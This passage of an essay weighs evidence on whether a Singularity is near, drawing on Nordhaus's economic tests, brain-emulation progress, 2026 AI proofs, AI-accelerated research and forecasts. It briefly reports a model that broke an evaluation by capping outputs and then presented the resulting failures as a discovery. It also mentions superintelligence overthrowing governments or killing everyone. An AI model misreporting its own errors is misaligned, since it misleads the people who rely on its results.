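Vinge's symptoms of failure are more specific. In 1993 he wrote that hardware progress might level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) added software projects that fail too badly for any amount of money to hide. Customers would then stop wanting faster chips because nobody could write programs that used them well, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics allowed further progress. By 2040, elderly technology enthusiasts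 would be asking, "where's the Singularity?"

Twenty years later, the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling checked the list in an essay for Edge (2013) and reported that "All the symptoms are absent." He wrote that computer hardware was not accelerating beyond anyone's control, that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that a Singularity had no business model and no powerful group that wanted one. The last point is now out of date, since OpenAI and its competitors openly pursue superintelligence. But Sterling was right to treat the claim as something living people could check, and they can now check his answer too.

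### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) proposes tests that rely on official statistics. He defines the Singularity, without mentioning uploading, as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, which anyone still alive could confirm.

Nordhaus notes that computers can improve enormously without transforming the economy, because people "cannot eat the electronic output." Their effect depends on how easily information technology can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch to cheaper computing so heavily that its share of their costs rises; when it is below 1, that share falls. For example, if computers can only help a restaurant's cooks, even free computing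 will not produce many more meals, but if robots can replace the cooks, the number of available people no longer limits the number of meals.

He first looked for this kind of switching among consumers, using American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, unlimited growth would have to come from production anyway, not from consumers' choices.

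In production, an elasticity above 1 lets machines take over a growing share of the work. Once they do nearly all of it, and leaving out wear and tear,

growth rate = h + s × (Y/K).

Here h is the rate at which machines become more productive, s is the share of output that people invest in more machines, and Y/K is the yearly output per unit of capital. Better machines produce more, so Y/K also rises at the rate h, and growth keeps accelerating. In an invented example where h is 10 percent, s is 20 percent and Y/K starts at one third, growth would be about 17 percent a year at first, 28 percent after ten years and 59 percent after twenty.

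Nordhaus also simulated the long period before this stage, assuming a constant workforce, machines that improved by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Economic growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising 200 percent a year, even though workers received a tiny share of total income. In that scenario, people with ordinary brains could verify the Singularity from the growth in their own wages.

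He used the model to derive five signs that a Singularity was approaching, and added a sixth test in case official statistics were missing it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of these every month. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings from July 1, 2026.

| Sign | Nordhaus, with data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
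|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | Dropped as too hard to track |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Negative | Dropped because the effect could go either way |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
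| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out until better data are available |

Nordhaus's most important negative result concerned productivity, whose growth peaked in the 1950s and had been slow since 1970. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that the statistics failed to capture what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus replied that if businesses were getting much better computers than the statistics showed, the industries that used them would show rapid unexplained productivity gains, and most did not.

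He got his dates by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. The actual share was around 40 percent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would need

(80 − 40) / 0.47 = 85 years,

which gives 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The arithmetic assumes a straight line, but in his own model the process accelerates. If the economy really were on such a path, the estimate would probably be too late.

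Two of his other tests may not work as he intended. He counted a slowly falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a Singularity. The Stanford lab expects the ratio to fall eventually if machines drive growth, because each machine would produce more and more. A low elasticity might not rule out a Singularity either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a paper in economic theory, derives runaway growth without assuming that capital and labor are easy substitutes overall. In its model, data from a growing economy make machines more productive. Because machines can do the same individual tasks as people, this effect eventually outweighs the economy's need for many different tasks.

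The lab added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation to the ones it kept from Nordhaus, for a total of 12. It sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation, rating six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence, two as strong evidence and none as contradictory. To rate an indicator, the researchers use its history up to 2019 to simulate the values it might have taken since then if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong.

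If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators (20%) would reach at least the mild level by chance. Six did, which is a real difference. But the researchers deliberately counted old trends, so an indicator can be rated strong just because it kept rising as it did before modern AI. This is true of both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of business assets in software and research.

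Real interest rates may give earlier warning, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. The rating for real interest rates in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker has risen from neutral to mild. Heavy government borrowing can also push interest rates up, so the change is only a hint.

Economists also disagree about whether productivity has begun to accelerate. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered a "harvest phase." CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this kind of reading. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But total factor productivity, which measures the output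 that extra labor and capital do not explain, grew by only 0.07 percent after adjusting for how hard businesses were working their existing labor and equipment. One year of data cannot settle whether productivity is accelerating, but it does not look much like the start of explosive growth.

In a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant thought such economic evidence would put the chance of a Singularity by 2100 below half but leave a meaningful chance of one soon. The participant objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. The tests are also much better suited to a gradual Singularity than a sudden one. If AI systems crossed some threshold and then improved themselves within days, the economic data might look ordinary until the end. Vinge's hard takeoff would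 take less than 100 hours, so it would be over before the next quarterly growth figures came out.

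## Whether AI or brain emulation is nearer to superhuman intelligence

Economic data might miss a sudden Singularity, but anyone can follow progress in AI and brain emulation, the two technologies that could start one. If AI systems surpass the best human minds while nobody can emulate a human brain, then uploading was not needed to cause the Singularity. If AI stalls and brain emulation keeps advancing, uploading will look much more important than it does now. In November 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, while the best models of a worm with 300 neurons reproduce crawling and a few other simple behaviors.

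### How much of a brain researchers can copy

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field's progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains. The work consists of recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring, and building a computer model that combines the two.

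Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only needs to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. By that standard, nobody has emulated a whole brain of any size, though researchers have made real progress with small ones.

In 1986, biologists published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to turn this knowledge into a working digital worm since 2011. Its model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or navigate by smell or temperature. A newer model, BAAIWorm, combines simple sensory signals and moves in a realistic zigzag.

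In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Models based on fly wiring have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming, but they leave out most of the chemical signals that change how a brain works, such as those that accompany hunger or sleep.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimeter, with roughly 16,000 identified cells. People have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

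| | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 in the whole body | Whole nervous system | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Neural responses in feeding, grooming and similar behaviors |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred by software |
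| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | 0.00007% of the brain | No particular brain, only simplified networks of similar size |

Researchers run the simplified networks in the last row on large clusters of computers to test whether the hardware can handle so many neurons. The networks don't reproduce any person's thinking or behavior. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

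### Why a wiring diagram is not a working brain

Biologists have had a map of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, and it is the clearest example of the limits of such maps. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet but little about the chemistry of the connection. Without knowing which chemical one cell releases and which receptors the other has, a modeler can't tell how strong the signal is or what it does.

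Some signals don't follow the wiring at all. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate individual neurons in a worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses.

A map also records a dead brain at a single moment. It doesn't contain the rules by which connections grow stronger or weaker as an animal learns, and an upload without those rules couldn't form new memories.

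Recordings of living brains could supply much of what is missing, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to catch each pulse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording extremely difficult in mammals. They would instead use small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behavior, then apply what they learn to maps of larger brains, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

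The costs of mapping are more encouraging. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish, after adjusting for inflation. At $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion.

If the price fell by the same factor again, to about 60 cents, the total would be around $52 billion, which a rich government or technology company could afford. But human neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's, so the real cost would probably be higher, and it would pay only for a map of the wiring.

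The report's key findings suggest that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. But human emulation is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which describes it as a matter of "when, not if."

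### What AI could do by late 2026

AI researchers, by comparison, have made remarkable progress this autumn. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Programmers usually settle for an approximate answer because finding the best one takes too long. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

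Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a Unique Games proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes her first reactions to the AI proof. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she described the new mathematical code at its center as "some alien craziness." The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but a day after the release almost no human seemed to understand it. Three computer scientists who had heard rumors of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

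Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away.

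Real AI systems still have trouble with ordinary office work, whereas Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, could solve the Riemann hypothesis. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

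Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in an earlier round of the same project, meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models, but it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. But Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

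Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, because it still falls well behind in some areas. By Vinge's stricter standard, which allows no such gaps, superhuman AI has not arrived. The unevenness also makes progress hard to summarize in one number, since a system can be far beyond any human at proving theorems and still need a person to notice that its experiment is broken.

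### AI systems that help to build AI

For an intelligence explosion, skill at AI research matters more than skill at designing charts. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. It examined staffing, computing power, staff surveys and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

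These figures are uncertain. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

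A small experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers controlled the conditions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. The researchers randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked

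8 / 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast.

The experiment compared two AI systems on one task with an easily measured goal. It didn't test how well people would do with no AI, or whether the newer model would help anyone decide which program was worth speeding up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel collects in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. This spending shows how much the researchers use the agents, but it is only indirect evidence of how much the agents help them.

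If AI doubled the pace of research once and never raised it again, ten years of progress would take five. An intelligence explosion requires improved systems to keep raising the pace. The 2026 evidence is consistent with either the beginning of Good's feedback process or a large, one-time gain.

### How soon forecasters expect superhuman AI

Patel changed his mind during 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had been "moderately bearish" about the short term (Patel, 2025). AI companies were teaching their models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, by training them on tasks with checkable outcomes. He argued that this effort would soon be pointless if the companies were close to an AI that could learn as people do.

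By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel replies that they solved the Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, but an AI company mainly wants a method that improves its models, which it can test by trying it.

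He supports this with the history of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available. A tireless system that had read everything might have combined those ideas sooner.

Patel is probably right that AI research contains a lot of this kind of work. But testing a method is useful only if the researcher interprets the results correctly, and GPT-6 Astra failed to do that in Epoch's pilot experiment. We also can't infer from the transformer's history how many similar discoveries are left. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still accepts that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

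Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful that better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss the software loop on its own, with a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. The crucial question is whether the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements or soon run out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect it to continue that long. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then accelerate.

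The table below lists their forecasts and one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The last row gives the Allen Institute's estimate for brain emulation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows AI down | One chance in three within a year |
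| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | The same explosion as Kokotajlo | 10 to 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |
| Allen Institute | Emulation of a human brain | A few decades |

The rows describe different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Still, even Erdil's median for full automation comes before a human brain emulation, if "a few decades" means at least two. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports an earlier, more skeptical estimate of his, that AI would need 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy. On that schedule, AI and emulation might have arrived at about the same time.

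Forecasters can all be wrong at once, especially when they react to the same impressive news. Patel changed his forecast a lot in under a year, and he could change it back if AI progress is disappointing in 2027. But if AI stopped improving, progress toward brain emulation would probably slow down too, because the people who map brains depend on AI to trace neurons.

### Whether training on human writing copies human minds

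Engineers made the systems that proved these theorems without scanning a brain. They train a large artificial neural network to predict text that people have written, then train it further by rewarding good answers. The network takes its name and some early inspiration from biology, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the longer report, calls modern AI designs "fundamentally different" from brains.

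Someone who thinks uploading is necessary could answer that writing records human thought, so training an AI system on billions of pages loosely copies human minds and is therefore a kind of uploading. Lanier's description of AI as a collaboration among the people who wrote its training data can suggest a similar idea.

Today's language models could not exist without human writing, from which they have learned facts, habits of argument and styles of speech. If these systems lead to the Singularity, it will have depended on the work of human minds.

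But uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind, and writing contains too little of anyone's mind for that. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If it were asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, while a true emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

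A rough calculation shows how much is missing. Suppose a woman writes 500 words in her diary every day for 50 years. She produces about 9 million words, which fit into roughly 55 megabytes. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. If describing each one took only a single byte, the description would be

100 trillion bytes / 55 million bytes = about 2 million times as large as the diary.

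Some of that detail surely makes no difference to who she is, and what a language model has learned about people in general would help it infer the rest. Even so, many different brains could have produced the same diary. Adding other people's diaries doesn't solve the problem, because they are evidence about other brains.

Training by reward weakens the comparison further. A model that is rewarded for each correct proof can discover methods that appear nowhere in its training data. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games. The code at the center of the Unique Games proof is also hard to describe as a copy of human thinking, since an expert who had spent years on the problem called the code alien.

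If "uploading" is defined broadly enough to cover language models, then a student who learns physics from Newton's books has partly uploaded Newton. No writer leaves a body behind or wakes up in a computer because a company trained a model on their work. Uploading in this broad sense is unrelated to the choice between uploading and annihilation that Lanier described, and it would give nobody a way to keep up with the machines.

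### Uploading as a result of advanced AI

AI already does much of the work of mapping brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Taking the images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Since then, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI methods have cut some key error rates by a factor of ten or more. For pieces of mammalian brain about a cubic millimeter in size, this has brought the cost of correction down to roughly the cost of taking the images.

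Better AI could help with other stages of brain emulation too, such as storing the scans. A mouse brain imaged in fine detail would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and a human brain more than 2,000 times as much. AI compression has shrunk some brain data by a factor of up to 128. A superhuman AI might also work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which is the hardest part of emulation.

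It would still have to build a great deal of equipment. The Wellcome estimate assumed 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so the same machines working at the same speed would have to number almost

20 × 3,000 = 60,000

to finish in five years. That is far beyond any neuroscience laboratory, though not beyond an economy in which robots build factories. Preserved tissue doesn't decay while it waits, so scanning a brain is mostly a matter of cost and patience. Experiments on living neurons would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

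If events happen in this order, uploading will be a result of the Singularity, because AI will have surpassed people first and then made it practical to copy them. Kurzweil also expects superhuman AI before most of the changes to people's brains, though he expects the scanning technology in the 2030s. Chalmers hopes to be uploaded before he dies, which would depend on how soon the machines began working on neuroscience and whether they or their owners wanted that work done.

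A Singularity caused by AI could make uploading possible without anyone ever being uploaded. A superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no one to upload, and one that ran the economy for its own purposes might spend nothing on scanning human brains. Even with a friendly superintelligence, most people might prefer a cure for aging.

The order could also change if governments stopped AI development before it reached a superhuman level and kept it stopped for decades. But the ban would have to be strict enough to keep AI below human level while still allowing emulation researchers to use software good enough to trace the brain's 86 billion neurons.
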